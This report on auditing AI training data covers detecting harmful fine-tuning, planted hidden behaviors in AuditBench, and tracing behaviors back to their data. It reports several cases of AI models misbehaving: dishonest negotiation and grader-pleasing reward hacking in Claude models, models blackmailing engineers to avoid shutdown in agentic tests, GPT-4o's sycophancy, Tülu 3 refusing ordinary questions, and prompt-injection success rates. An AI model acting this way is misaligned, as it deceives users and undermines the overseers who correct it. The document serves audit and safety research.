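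Egler and colleagues report a detection rate of 56.2 percent as their main result, but it depends on allowing a single false alarm. If the threshold is strict enough to rule out that alarm, the same agent with the same tools flags only 6.2 percent. The detection rate of the version with adapted safety tests barely changes, so that version is the safer choice on this evidence. The false alarm rate is also very uncertain because all 100 harmless audits came from five jobs. Even if the audits had been independent, one alarm in 100 would be consistent with a true rate as high as 5 percent.

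A false positive rate of 1 percent could still be too high for a busy service. If customers submitted 100,000 jobs and 100 of them were harmful, the agent would flag about 56 of the harmful jobs and 999 harmless ones, so only about one flag in 19 would be correct. A flag is more likely to be correct when the auditor has other good reasons to suspect a particular developer.

Some of the false alarms were reasonable. Fine-tuning on harmless data can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards, and a model trained on Kashmiri text sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests. Nothing was wrong with the text, so a person who only read it would have approved the job. The agent detected the change because it could compare the model's answers before and after training.

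Repeating the audit also helped. A single agent with the data and ordinary questions flagged 5.6 percent of harmful audits without a false alarm. A supervising agent that reviewed ten such audits and could investigate further flagged 49.4 percent, also without a false alarm. One agent may focus too much on a few odd examples, and the supervisor can check whether the other agents found the same thing.

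Agents can find some behaviors without training data. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country, in each of 56 models. An agent identified the behavior in 35.5 percent of its attempts through conversation alone, and in 58.0 percent with the best additional tool, which generated many varied openings for the model to continue. These figures aren't comparable with those of Egler and colleagues, because every model had a planted behavior and the agent had ten guesses. Training data is least necessary for finding behaviors such as flattery, which a model will usually show in front of the auditor. A behavior that appears only in unusual circumstances is much easier to find if the data reveals those circumstances.

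### From hard cases to ordinary data

An auditor with limited access can use these results to decide what to ask for. The data alone is worth having when the auditor can recognize a bad pattern in it, even if the pattern appears in only a few examples or the auditor can't tell how far its effects will spread. If the examples look ordinary, reading them is a poor substitute for testing the trained model, and an approval based only on reading them means little. For a small dataset, the best evidence would come from training the original model on it twice, once with the suspicious examples and once without them.

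None of the studies gives an error rate for a developer's ordinary training data. Ye and colleagues searched for data that would deceive a reader, then chose the 64 datasets to cover a range of difficulty. The same experts would have scored differently on a different selection, so the 63 percent score does not show that experts misjudge more than a third of real datasets.

For example, suppose a reader correctly predicts 90 percent of side effects that are visible in the data and 10 percent of those that are hidden. With the same skill, the reader would predict 82 percent of all side effects if one in ten were hidden, but only 18 percent if nine in ten were. Nobody knows what proportion of side effects is hidden in real training data.

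Behavior could be easier to predict from real training data than from the test cases, because most training teaches roughly what its examples show. It could also be harder, because a developer combines many large datasets and adds reinforcement learning. Ye and colleagues used 150 examples at a time, Chen and colleagues used 1,000, and both studied only supervised fine-tuning.

To measure the error rate, researchers would need to draw datasets at random from a developer's real training files and have auditors write down their predictions, including predictions that nothing unusual will happen. The developer would then train the model with and without each dataset and test for a broad range of behaviors, not just the ones the auditors named. It would have to repeat each run several times, since a third of the side effects that Ye and colleagues rechecked did not replicate. This would be expensive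 for a large model, and only the developer has both the files and the computers.

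## Tracing a deployed model's behavior back to its training data

Once a model has shown a behavior, an auditor knows which side effect to look for. Searching the training files for the word "goblin" takes seconds, but nobody would have thought to do it before OpenAI's models started talking about goblins. An auditor working backward from a behavior can also be misled, because a million records will contain something that seems to explain almost any behavior. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published such investigations, with evidence ranging from a few sentences to detailed comparisons of training outputs.

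### Business training and dishonesty in Claude Opus 4.7

Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.7 in business skills and in dealing with adversarial agents, such as other AI systems that try to cheat it. The *System Card* for the next model, Claude Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, reports that this training "inadvertently contributed to misaligned behavior including dishonesty" and that Anthropic removed it for Opus 4.8.

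The system card discusses the effect on Vending-Bench 2, a simulation in which a model manages a retail business. Andon Labs, which reviewed the results, found no clear cases in Opus 4.8 of the concerning behavior that earlier models had shown. Opus 4.8 was also worse at running the business, because it fell for scams more easily and negotiated worse deals. Anthropic is working on training to improve the model's business skills while keeping it honest.

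This is the pattern to expect if the removed training had taught both the skills and the dishonesty. But Opus 4.8 also differed from Opus 4.7 in other ways. Anthropic doesn't explain how it identified the business training as a cause or how much of the dishonesty that training accounts for. It also doesn't report retraining Opus 4.7 without that data as a test. Ye and colleagues write that the discovery came after Opus 4.7 was in use, though the system card gives no date.

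If the removed training had taught Opus 4.7 to resist manipulation, Opus 4.8 might be easier to manipulate in other settings. The blogger thezvi suggests in *Claude Opus 4.8* that this is why the new model is worse at resisting prompt injection attacks, which hide instructions in material the model reads. Anthropic's figures are mixed. The table shows how often a single attempt succeeded when the models could reason before acting and had no additional safeguards.

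| Setting | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 2.34% | 7.03% |
| Operating a computer through its screen | 0.46% | 7.14% |
| Web browsing | 40.0% | 31.5% |

Professional testers developed the browsing attacks against Opus 4.7, which may be why they worked better on that model. The other two rows fit thezvi's explanation, but they would also fit any other training change that made Opus 4.8 less cautious.

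The case provides better evidence about intent because Anthropic gave up some business performance to remove the dishonesty, which it would have had little reason to do if it had wanted a dishonest negotiator. An auditor could check this account against dated records of when staff linked the training to the dishonesty and which models were trained on the data afterwards.

Training logs could also show when a behavior first appeared and whether it earned a high score. Anthropic sampled several hundred thousand transcripts from Opus 4.8's reinforcement learning, used Opus 4.7 to summarize them, and had researchers review the summaries. In about one in 1,000 training episodes, Opus 4.8 considered how to please a grader in a way that didn't match the purpose of the task. Researchers could review Opus 4.7's business training in the same way, looking for lies and comparing their scores with those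 of honest attempts.

### The update that made GPT-4o flatter its users

OpenAI had a narrower search in April 2025 because GPT-4o's excessive flattery began with a single update. The company first said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In a longer account in May, it listed several changes in the update, including a reward signal based on users' ratings. Its early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that together they may have made the model more sycophantic.

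Withdrawing the update restored a version that flattered users less, which is good evidence that something in the update had increased the flattery. But OpenAI withdrew all the changes at once, so the withdrawal couldn't show how much the thumbs-up signal had contributed. To find out, the company would have had to train versions of the model that each left out one change, and it published no such comparison.

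Before the release, OpenAI's standard tests looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. The trial was a poor check on the reward signal because both depended on what users liked. If people enjoy flattery, they will reward it in training and approve of it in the trial. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release specifically measured sycophancy, even though its Model Spec told the model not to flatter people.

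Some expert testers had noticed that the model's behavior seemed slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because the other results were good. An auditor who wanted to know whether the company had knowingly accepted the flattery should ask for those testers' comments. The comments would show whether any tester had clearly warned OpenAI, for example by writing "it praises everything I show it," or whether they had said only that the tone felt strange.

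### OpenAI's goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) investigates a less serious problem in more detail. In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that ChatGPT was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include them in the check. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175 percent since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52 percent.

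The habit grew with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI noticed it was especially common among users who had selected ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality. That personality accounted for 2.5 percent of responses but 66.7 percent of goblin mentions, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT's output. The personality's instructions called for playful language, but there is no reference to creatures in the passages OpenAI published.

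OpenAI looked for a cause in training by using its coding agent, Codex, to compare responses to the same task with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". In 76.2 percent of the datasets it checked, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to score the responses with these words higher. Because the responses answered the same task, the difference can't be explained just by goblins coming up in easier tasks. But the goblin responses may also have been more playful in other ways, and OpenAI doesn't report how large the score differences were. An auditor could test the word's effect by replacing "goblin" with a duller word, leaving the rest of the response unchanged, and checking whether the score fell.

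The reward applied only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but during training, mentions of goblins increased by nearly the same proportion without the instructions as with them. OpenAI attributes this partly to a feedback loop in which the reward favored responses with goblins, some of the model's responses became fine-tuning data, and training on them made the model even more likely to mention goblins. When OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data, it found many examples with goblins and gremlins. It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as other verbal tics, but found that most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

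Goblin mentions fell in GPT-5.4 Thinking after OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, then rose again in GPT-5.5, which never had that personality. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. The rise is consistent with the feedback loop, because the fine-tuning data still contained goblin mentions even though the Nerdy instructions were gone. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, but it gives no figures for a model trained after both changes.

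OpenAI added an instruction for GPT-5.5 in Codex to suppress the model's habit of mentioning goblins. An auditor who read the model's fine-tuning data at the time would have found many examples of that habit, even though the company was trying to stop it. Finding a behavior in a current model's training data is therefore weak evidence that the developer still wants it, or ever did.

### Accidental patterns in blocks of data

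The Nerdy reward was meant to teach a style, but it also taught the model to favor certain words. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Chunky Post-Training* that such accidents happen because developers assemble post-training data from many separate chunks. Each chunk is meant to teach one behavior, but its examples may also share a format or a recurring word, and the model can learn to respond to those features instead.

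The researchers built two tools. One of them, SURF, searches for failures by prompting a model. An auditor describes a failure, such as contradicting a user who is right, and a language model writes prompts that combine up to five features, such as being in Russian or about cars. Another model scores the tested model's responses from 0 to 100 for how badly they fail, and SURF is more likely to reuse features from high-scoring prompts in the next round.

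TURF then searches the training data for an explanation:

1. A language model lists ten features of every training prompt and ten of every training response. The tool sorts the prompt features into 25,000 groups of similar features.
2. For a failed response, the tool identifies the features most responsible for the failure, such as code that the user didn't ask for.
3. It finds the 1,000 most similar response features in the training data.
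4. It counts which groups of prompt features accompany those responses, and picks the feature of the failed prompt whose group has the highest count.

Murray and colleagues applied TURF and simpler keyword searches to Tülu 3, an open model that the Allen Institute for AI fine-tuned on about 940,000 prompts.

| Tülu 3's behavior | Pattern in its fine-tuning data |
|---|---|
| Writes unrequested code when a prompt uses formal words | "Elucidate" appears about 2,000 times, 85% of them in one coding dataset |
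| Claims that the Allen Institute made other companies' models | 220 prompts teach the model who made it |
| Refuses ordinary questions about the iPhone 13 | Several examples refuse to give technical details of that phone |
| Invents the output of mathematical software | In one dataset, 23% of prompts use LaTeX, a notation for formulas, and 65% of responses use the software |

For the unrequested code, 831 of the 1,000 matches had formal, elaborate prompts. That number would mean little if most of Tülu 3's prompts were formal, so the concentration of "elucidate" in one coding dataset is supporting evidence. For the claims about who made other models, the count was only 212 because few prompts in the data concern the model's identity, but a low count can still point to the right examples when the pattern is rare.

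The researchers checked some of these explanations by changing the prompts. When they added LaTeX to mathematics questions without altering their meaning, Tülu 3 used the software 50 percent more often and gave fewer correct answers. They also rewrote 1,500 reasoning questions in the style of Tülu 3's data-extraction exercises, which ask for very short answers. Tülu 3's answers became 70 percent shorter on average, and its accuracy fell by 14 percent. The new style barely affected Qwen2, a model from another developer, so the questions hadn't simply become harder.

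SURF found similar failures in models whose training data is secret. When asked "Is 5+8=13?", Claude Haiku 4.5 replied that this was incorrect and the correct answer was 5+8=13. Haiku rejected "Is 2+5=7?" in all 20 trials but never rejected "Can 2+5=7?", which suggests it had learned to react to the wording. An outsider could guess that Haiku's training included too many examples of correcting users, but would need Anthropic's data to check.

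TURF covers only fine-tuning data. Tülu 3's later training on preferences and automatically checked answers strengthened some of the accidental patterns and weakened others, and the researchers found no simple rule for predicting which. The patterns they measured generally survived, so it was still reasonable to look for their origin in the fine-tuning data.

### Estimating the influence of one example

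TURF looks for training examples that resemble the failure. An influence function instead estimates how the model would have behaved without a particular example, using the trained weights and some calculus. An Anthropic study published in August 2023 used influence functions to find training examples that contribute to a given output.

Let f be a measure of the behavior, such as the log probability of a flattering answer, and let θ be the trained model's weights. If training minimized the average loss over n examples, removing example z changes f by approximately

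change in f ≈ (1/n) · ∇f(θ)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z, θ)

L(z, θ) is the loss on the example, and its gradient, ∇L, shows how that loss changes as each weight changes. ∇f does the same for the behavior. The Hessian, H, describes how the gradient of the average loss changes around the trained weights. Multiplying by its inverse converts the missing example's effect on that gradient into an estimated shift in the weights, and ∇f converts that shift into a change in behavior.

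Suppose a toy model has one weight, the amount of praise it gives. It learns from three examples with praise levels of 2, 4 and 9, and the loss on each is half the squared difference between the example and the weight. Training sets the weight to the average, 5. To estimate the effect of removing the 9, the formula uses a gradient of 5 − 9 = −4 and a Hessian of 1, so the predicted change is −4/3 and the predicted weight is about 3.67. Retraining on the remaining two examples gives a weight of 3.

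The formula gives the right direction but only two-thirds of the change, because it assumes that the removed example is a tiny part of the data. In this toy model, the estimate for removing a tenth of the data would be 90 percent of the true change, and the error for removing one example in a million would be negligible. The estimate is therefore less reliable for an auditor who suspects a whole block of data than for one who suspects a single record.

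Large models cause more serious problems. The Hessian has one entry for every pair of weights, or 64 quintillion for a model with 8 billion weights, so researchers have to approximate it. They also need a gradient for every training example they want to compare, so searching the full dataset takes a lot of computation. The formula assumes that training reached a minimum of the loss, but developers usually stop earlier. A large network also has many sets of weights that fit the data about equally well, and retraining may produce a different one. The estimates can then differ considerably from the results of retraining.

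Reinforcement learning doesn't fit the formula well either. Removing one task changes the model, which changes its attempts at every later task. Even an accurate influence score would describe only how an example affected the model. A record about negotiating with suppliers could have a high score for dishonesty whether its writer wanted a dishonest model or never considered the possibility.

### Matching an answer to training text

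OLMoTrace, a tool from the Allen Institute, finds long passages in an Olmo model's answer that also appear word for word in the model's training data, then shows the user the documents that contain them. It can do this within seconds because the institute has indexed the data in advance, and outsiders can use it because the data is public. A user who suspects the model has copied a paragraph or repeated a false claim can look for a source.

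An exact match between a model's answer and its training data shows that the model could have learned from that text, but not that the text caused the answer. Thousands of documents may contain the words "Paris is the capital of France," and deleting any one of them would probably not change the model's answer. The model could also have learned the fact from documents that word it differently, which an exact search would miss.

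Many side effects of training have no matching text in the training data. A model that praises the Nazis after fine-tuning on insecure code has no passages about Nazis in its fine-tuning data, and a student model that acquired a preference for owls was trained only on numbers.

Training examples that match a model's behavior can also be the result of an earlier cause. The mentions of goblins in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data probably came in part from models that already tended to mention them. Someone who searched only that data might have blamed the examples and missed the reward that had originally encouraged the mentions.

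### Retraining without the suspect data

The strongest test of a suspected cause is to retrain the model without it and compare the results. Murray and colleagues did this for Tülu 3's tendency to deny facts. For example, when they asked what year Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, the model replied that he had not invented it. The researchers suspected about 250 training examples in which the assistant correctly denied a false claim, such as that James Watt invented the airplane. These examples were part of a dataset of roughly 11,000 prompts used to train the model to push back against users.

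They trained models with varying numbers of these denials and of examples that confirmed true inventions. Removing denials or adding confirmations made the models deny true facts less often. All the models still rejected more than 90 percent of false claims, so the change hadn't made them agree with everything. Leaving the pushback dataset out of the rest of the training mix also reduced false denials, so the 250 examples were not the only cause.

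Another experiment examined Tülu 3's tendency to end mathematics solutions with "I hope it is correct". The phrase appeared in more than 100,000 training examples, mostly after two-part questions. When the researchers deleted it from the examples and retrained the model, it never used the phrase for two-part questions, so the habit had not come from pretraining. Each of these experiments changed a known part of the data and kept the rest of the training unchanged, unlike the comparison between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8.

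Removing one suspected cause at a time can mislead when more than one cause is enough to produce the behavior. In the goblin case, OpenAI suspected both the reward and the fine-tuning examples. The table shows possible results of testing both, using invented numbers of goblins per 1,000 responses.

| | Goblin examples kept | Goblin examples removed |
|---|---|---|
| Nerdy reward kept | 10 | 9 |
| Nerdy reward removed | 9 | 1 |

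Two sources in the training data can each be enough to sustain a behavior. Removing only one then seems to have almost no effect, so an auditor who tests them just one at a time might conclude that neither contributes. Removing both stops the behavior, which shows that either one was enough.

The auditor also needs to know how much the behavior varies by chance. Repeating each run with the data in a different random order would help, as would a control run that removes the same number of randomly chosen records. If removing the suspect records cuts false denials from 60 to 20 percent, and removing random records cuts them only to 58 percent, the suspect records probably matter. If both runs give about 20 percent, something else caused the drop.

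A developer can often start from a saved base model and repeat only the post-training, which costs much less than training from scratch. Testing a smaller model is cheaper still. Murray and colleagues found several accidental patterns in Tülu 3 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, all trained on the same fine-tuning data. The smallest model learned the patterns most consistently, so a pattern may matter less in a large model than tests on a small one suggest.

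Researchers can't test whether missing data caused a behavior by removing data. In *Teaching Claude why*, Anthropic attributed misbehavior in agentic tests, such as blackmailing engineers to avoid a shutdown, largely to the pretrained model. There was no specific set of bad data to delete, so Anthropic added documents in line with its constitution, conversations that showed good responses to hard questions, and a wider variety of training environments. All three reduced misaligned behavior in tests that the training had not included. These results show that the additions helped, but they don't prove that missing data caused the misbehavior, because added data can also correct a problem that has another cause.

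### Which investigations become public

Anthropic and OpenAI investigated their own models with full access to the data, and they chose what to publish. Readers can't tell how many other investigations failed or produced findings the company preferred to keep private. If a developer tries to trace ten faults and publishes only the three it solved, tracing will look more reliable than it is.

In an unusual check, Anthropic asked another of its models, Claude Mythos Preview, whether a near-final draft of the Opus 4.8 alignment assessment left out important concerns. The model had access to many internal Slack channels. It reported no false statements and no evidence of bad-faith omission, though it recommended acknowledging more clearly that no test specifically targeted gaming of the training process. However, Anthropic also told the model that the company didn't want to disclose competitively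 sensitive information, which could easily include details of the business training.

An outside auditor could ask for the developer's internal list of investigations, including those in which staff removed the suspected data and the behavior continued. In a later post about cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic says it has renewed its efforts to fix and remove training environments that encourage misaligned behavior. The auditor could ask which environments those were, what staff built each one to teach, and how long the company kept using it after someone reported a problem.

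## Contractor privacy, trade secrets and legal rights to inspect

A developer may have good reasons to refuse to share its ratings, rater guidelines or internal investigations. The files contain personal information about raters and users, and they may reveal methods that competitors would like to copy. *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024), from NTIA, the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications, names privacy, security and lawsuits against researchers as the three main risks of outside access. NTIA's answer is to vet researchers and control what they see, so an auditor often has to work with a restricted version of the evidence.

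### Personal details in the records

The most useful records for checking raters' work, such as completion times and reviewers' corrections, are also personnel records. Anyone who could link them to a name might learn that a particular person lost their job for suspected cheating, even though the suspicion may have been wrong.

Raters' backgrounds are even more sensitive, but they can change how an auditor interprets the ratings. Suppose a specification requires even-handed treatment of political views, yet raters usually rank left-leaning answers lower. The developer's hiring may explain the result if nearly all the raters vote for the same party, but the guidelines are a more likely cause if the raters are politically mixed. Expertise also matters, since a pharmacist and a history student may judge an answer about drug doses very differently. To check for either effect, the auditor needs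 raters' backgrounds linked to their ratings, but not their names.

Rated conversations can also identify users. OpenAI's filter missed some personal data in the conversations that Project Lily's reviewers read. A filter can find a phone number fairly easily, but it is more likely to miss identifying details, such as when a user describing her divorce mentions that she is the only dentist on a small island.

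The simplest remedy is to withhold every conversation that contains personal details, but this could distort the evidence. In an invented example, 10 percent of comparisons contain such details. Raters prefer the flattering response in 60 percent of those and 45 percent of the others, or 46.5 percent overall. After the developer withholds the personal conversations, the overall figure barely changes, to 45 percent, but the auditor can no longer discover that raters rewarded flattery when users talked about their own lives.

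Developers can keep more of the evidence by replacing personal details with invented ones, for example by changing a dentist on one island to a vet on another. The auditor could then compare a small sample with the originals on the developer's premises to check that the changes had not altered what raters were judging.

### What contractors can't discuss

Interviews with raters could fill gaps in the written guidelines, but confidentiality terms may prevent raters from talking. xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), filed in its lawsuit against California, describes terms signed by all its employees that, together with company policy, classify every part of the development process as non-public. A contractor with equally broad terms couldn't tell an auditor how a supervisor resolved a conflict between two rules, or that a manager told raters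 to ask a chatbot. The contractor may be the only source for such facts, because nobody wrote them down.

US trade-secret law has an exception for people who report a suspected crime or other violation of law in confidence to a government official or a lawyer. This exception would seldom help a rater who wanted to tell a private auditor that the guide rewards flattery, because the auditor isn't an official and flattery is usually legal.

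The developer can solve this problem by giving raters written permission to talk to the auditor. The staffing firm may need to give permission too, since many raters' contracts are with the firm. The auditor should also choose whom to invite and not tell either company who accepted. Otherwise the companies could select contented raters, and less contented ones might fear losing work if they took part.

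Auditors can also face legal risks. NTIA reports that several commenters on its inquiry proposed a safe harbor to protect researchers who study AI risks from intellectual property claims and other liability. A safe harbor that covered only researchers would not protect contractors who spoke to them.

### Rater codes and aggregate tables

If a developer replaces raters' names with codes, an auditor can still compare raters but can't contact them or check that someone listed as a nurse is one. If the codes change every month, the auditor also can't see whether individual raters changed their judgments after a new guide came out.

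Codes protect people poorly when the file contains a lot of background information. Suppose it lists 400 raters by country, age band and occupation, with 8 countries, 5 age bands and 10 occupations. That makes 400 possible combinations. If raters fell into them at random, the chance that a given rater shared a combination with nobody else would be

(1 − 1/400)^399 ≈ 37 percent

A colleague who knew those three facts about a rater would have a good chance of finding that person's entire work history. Broader categories reduce the risk. With 2 regions, 3 age bands and 4 kinds of work, there are only 24 combinations, with about 17 raters in each, but the auditor then can't separate nurses from pharmacists.

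Aggregate tables give group totals without individual ratings, so they can hide a pattern that appears only when two characteristics are combined. The table below shows invented win rates for flattering responses, with the same number of comparisons in each of the four groups.

| | Medical questions | Other questions | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staffing firm A | 70% | 30% | 50% |
| Staffing firm B | 30% | 70% | 50% |
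| Both firms | 50% | 50% | 50% |

An auditor who received one table by firm and another by subject would see 50 percent in every row. Only the table broken down by both firm and subject shows that firm A's raters favored flattery in medical answers, which might lead the auditor to a separate guide that firm A used.

Even totals can expose individuals. If a developer publishes a win rate for 20 raters and later one for the same group without one member, a reader can work out how the missing person rated. Differential privacy, a standard method for preventing this, adds random noise to each published total. For a count, the scale of the noise is

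scale = most records that one person can contribute / ε

where a smaller ε gives stronger protection. With the most common kind of noise, about 95 percent of published counts fall within three times the scale of the true count. Suppose that each user contributes one conversation and ε is 0.1, so the scale is 10. If 250 records promote a product, the published count would usually lie between 220 and 280, which is accurate enough for an audit.

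Protecting a rater takes far more noise, because one rater may have judged 500 of the comparisons. The noise scale rises to 5,000, and the published count could easily be wrong by 10,000, so the auditor would learn nothing about 250 promotional records. Rater codes and a binding confidentiality agreement would preserve much more of this evidence, but they rely on the auditor to keep the agreement.

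### Questions that run inside the developer's systems

OpenMined's *How to audit an AI model owned by someone else (part 1)* describes a way to analyze records without receiving them. OpenMined develops privacy software, and its system works as follows:

1. The developer loads the real records onto a server, along with mock records that have the same format but fake contents.
2. The auditor downloads the mock records and uses them to write and test a program that answers an audit question.
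3. The auditor sends the program to the developer for approval.
4. If the developer approves it, the program runs on the real records.
5. The auditor downloads the answer and nothing else.

An auditor could use this to ask how often raters preferred responses with compliments, by rater and by month. The auditor writes the program, so they can ask a wider range of questions than a fixed menu would allow. OpenMined demonstrates the system on a model's usage logs and leaves training data to later tutorials.

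The auditor never reads the real records, though, so they can't come across anything unexpected in them. In the real comments column, a supervisor might have told raters to reward compliments, but the fake comments in the mock file would give the auditor no reason to look for that instruction. The developer sees every question before answering it, so it learns what the auditor suspects and can refuse to answer. An audit report should list the refusals. Even a correct answer doesn't prove that the developer loaded all its files.

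The evidence is sometimes split between two companies, as when a developer has the ratings and a staffing firm has the raters' ages and home countries. OpenMined suggests combining such files in a secure enclave, a computer chip that can prove which program it is running. Each company can veto any use of its data. The auditor could learn whether older and younger raters disagreed about flattery without either company seeing the other's file, though all three would have to trust the chip.

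Rater guidelines need a different arrangement, because an auditor has to read them to understand how the rules and examples fit together. OpenMined describes the US government's research data centers, where approved researchers leave their electronics outside and work with sensitive data on a secure computer. Staff review the results before releasing them. An auditor could read a full set of guidelines in a room like that and leave with notes that staff have reviewed. Guidelines contain little personal information, so the main objection is that they may be trade secrets.

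### Methods that rivals could copy

In its motion, xAI argues that a model is only as good as its training data and that developers spend heavily to find sources their competitors lack. It claims trade secrets in the sources and sizes of its datasets and in its methods for cleaning them. A rival that knew these could find and fill gaps in its own data. Even a mixture of public sources could be valuable, because finding the right proportions takes work.

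The motion doesn't discuss rater guidelines or grading rubrics, but a similar argument applies to them. At Lambert's estimate of one to ten dollars per human preference judgment, 100,000 judgments cost between $100,000 and $1 million, while a rival with a copy of the file would pay nothing. A guide or rubric is even easier to copy because it is short, though it may contain lessons from months of mistakes.

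Some guidelines would also be dangerous to publish. NTIA warns that outside access can weaken a developer's controls against misuse. For example, a guide listing exactly which chemical details raters must treat as unsafe could help someone phrase a question to avoid a refusal.

These are strong reasons against publication but much weaker reasons against confidential review. Developers already show guidelines to hundreds or thousands of contractors, so one more reader who has signed a confidentiality agreement adds little risk. xAI cites court orders that protect AI training data from disclosure as evidence that the data is valuable, but those orders exist because courts let the other side's lawyers and experts see such material under restrictions.

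An auditor with the right expertise may also advise a competitor, and can't forget a useful rubric after reading it. Developers could reasonably ask auditors not to work for rivals for a period. But if developers can reject any auditor with industry experience, few people who can understand the files will be left.

### xAI's challenge to California's law

Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013), the law that xAI is fighting, requires far less than an audit. Since January 1, 2026, it has required developers of generative AI systems available to Californians to post a "high-level summary" of their training data. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces the twelve topics the summary must cover, including the data's sources, its size and whether it contains personal information.

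The California Legislature's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* covers post-training data, because it defines training to include fine-tuning. Instructions for raters are not among the twelve topics a developer must address. Two topics do concern the developer's aims, since it must describe how the datasets further the system's intended purpose and why it cleaned or modified them. But a developer could answer both in a sentence about making its assistant helpful and safe.

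OpenAI's summary shows how little detail a developer may provide. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the summary groups the data for all of OpenAI's systems into broad sources, such as public material, data from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. Readers learn that human trainers contributed to OpenAI's models, but not which models were trained on their work or what OpenAI told them to prefer.

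xAI sued in December 2025 and asked the court to block enforcement against it while the case continued. It argued that forcing it to publish trade secrets takes its property without compensation, that the law compels it to speak in violation of the First Amendment, and that terms such as "high-level summary" are unconstitutionally vague. It also argued that consumers care about how a model performs, which they can learn from test results, and that only competitors would benefit from details of the data.

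The argument about performance has some merit, since testing is usually a better guide to a model's behavior than a description of its data. But a test for political bias can't show whether the developer told its raters to favor one side. A summary under AB 2013 probably wouldn't show that either, so xAI's argument is stronger against this law than against access to the rater guidelines.

In *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, Sokhansanj (2026) explains that the property claim depends on how much detail the law requires. OpenAI and Anthropic had already posted general summaries without apparent difficulty. If California accepts those summaries, xAI would have to explain why its summary would reveal more. In xAI's favor, the law covers models released as far back as 2022, before developers could have known they would have to disclose anything.

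On March 4, 2026, District Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law. He wrote that xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals" made it difficult to find that the company was likely to win, as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). On free speech, he asked whether the law directly advanced a substantial state interest without going further than necessary. He thought consumers could use information about training data, but saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win on this point. Jones Walker's *When Courts Become the Regulator* stresses that the ruling did not decide whether the law is constitutional.

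xAI, now called SpaceXAI, appealed to the Ninth Circuit, which heard arguments on November 18, 2026. In *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*, Atkins (2026) reported that the judges appeared skeptical of the company's case and cited recent decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change. One of them also asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end, according to Popular AI. The court had not ruled by November 28, and the law remained in force.

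The ruling could affect laws that require much more than a summary. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* says xAI wants the court to apply strict scrutiny, a test that few disclosure laws would survive. A broad ruling on that basis could threaten safety laws in California, New York and Illinois, though a ruling based only on trade secrets would threaten them less. Sokhansanj points out that California's law, SB 53, lets developers remove trade secrets from what they publish, and a confidential audit doesn't require the developer to publish anything.

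In *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?*, Whitmer and Rashkovich (2026) defend AB 2013 by comparing the training-data summary it requires to an ingredient label. Rashkovich works for an organization that filed a brief against xAI. The comparison fairly describes the law and its limits for an auditor, who could learn from such a summary that a developer used human ratings, but not that the ratings rewarded flattery.

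### Inspection in *The New York Times v. OpenAI*

Courts can order much more access than AB 2013 gives the public. After the New York Times and other newspapers sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement, OpenAI gave the newspapers' lawyers and experts two virtual machines (computers simulated in software) on which they could search its training data for the newspapers' articles.

The newspapers' lawyers told the court in a November 2024 letter that they had spent more than 150 hours searching, and that OpenAI's engineers had then erased their work on one of the machines. OpenAI recovered most of the data, but without the original folder structure and file names, so the newspapers could not use it to show where their articles had been used. The lawyers wrote that they had no reason to believe the deletion was intentional. OpenAI blamed a configuration change that the newspapers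 had requested and denied that any files were lost.

An auditor who works on a developer's machines should make sure the developer can't delete the results. An independent custodian could keep an encrypted copy, which would protect the auditor's work without releasing the training data.

The parties protected confidential material with several sets of rules. Under the US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulated order regarding protective order in NYT and newspapers cases* (2025), a separate order covers source code in the most confidential category. In another copyright case against OpenAI, *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, a 2024 order arranged for lawyers to inspect training data on a secured computer without internet access.

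OpenAI also tried to stop one of the newspapers' experts, the computer scientist Ricardo Baeza-Yates, from seeing confidential documents because he worked for another AI company, Theodora AI. A judge ruled against OpenAI because it had not shown that Theodora was a "meaningful competitor", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails to Block AI Researcher From Seeing Files in NYT Row* (2025). The same test would be sensible for auditors, because it excludes people who could exploit the secrets but not everyone who works in AI.

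Users' privacy caused a longer dispute. In May 2025, the court ordered OpenAI to preserve all its output logs, including conversations that users chose to delete. OpenAI objected in *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation et al Entry 598* (2025) that the order threatened the privacy of hundreds of millions of people. Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights* (2025) describes the judge's orders in the case as attempts to balance transparency against privacy.

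The newspapers eventually obtained a large sample of conversations. eWeek's *OpenAI Ordered to Hand Over 20M ChatGPT Logs* (2025) reports that the judge ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million, with identifying details removed. In March 2026 she ordered it to produce another 88 million output logs, from before the company introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT from reproducing protected text. She also ordered OpenAI to hand over parts of its president's journal, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

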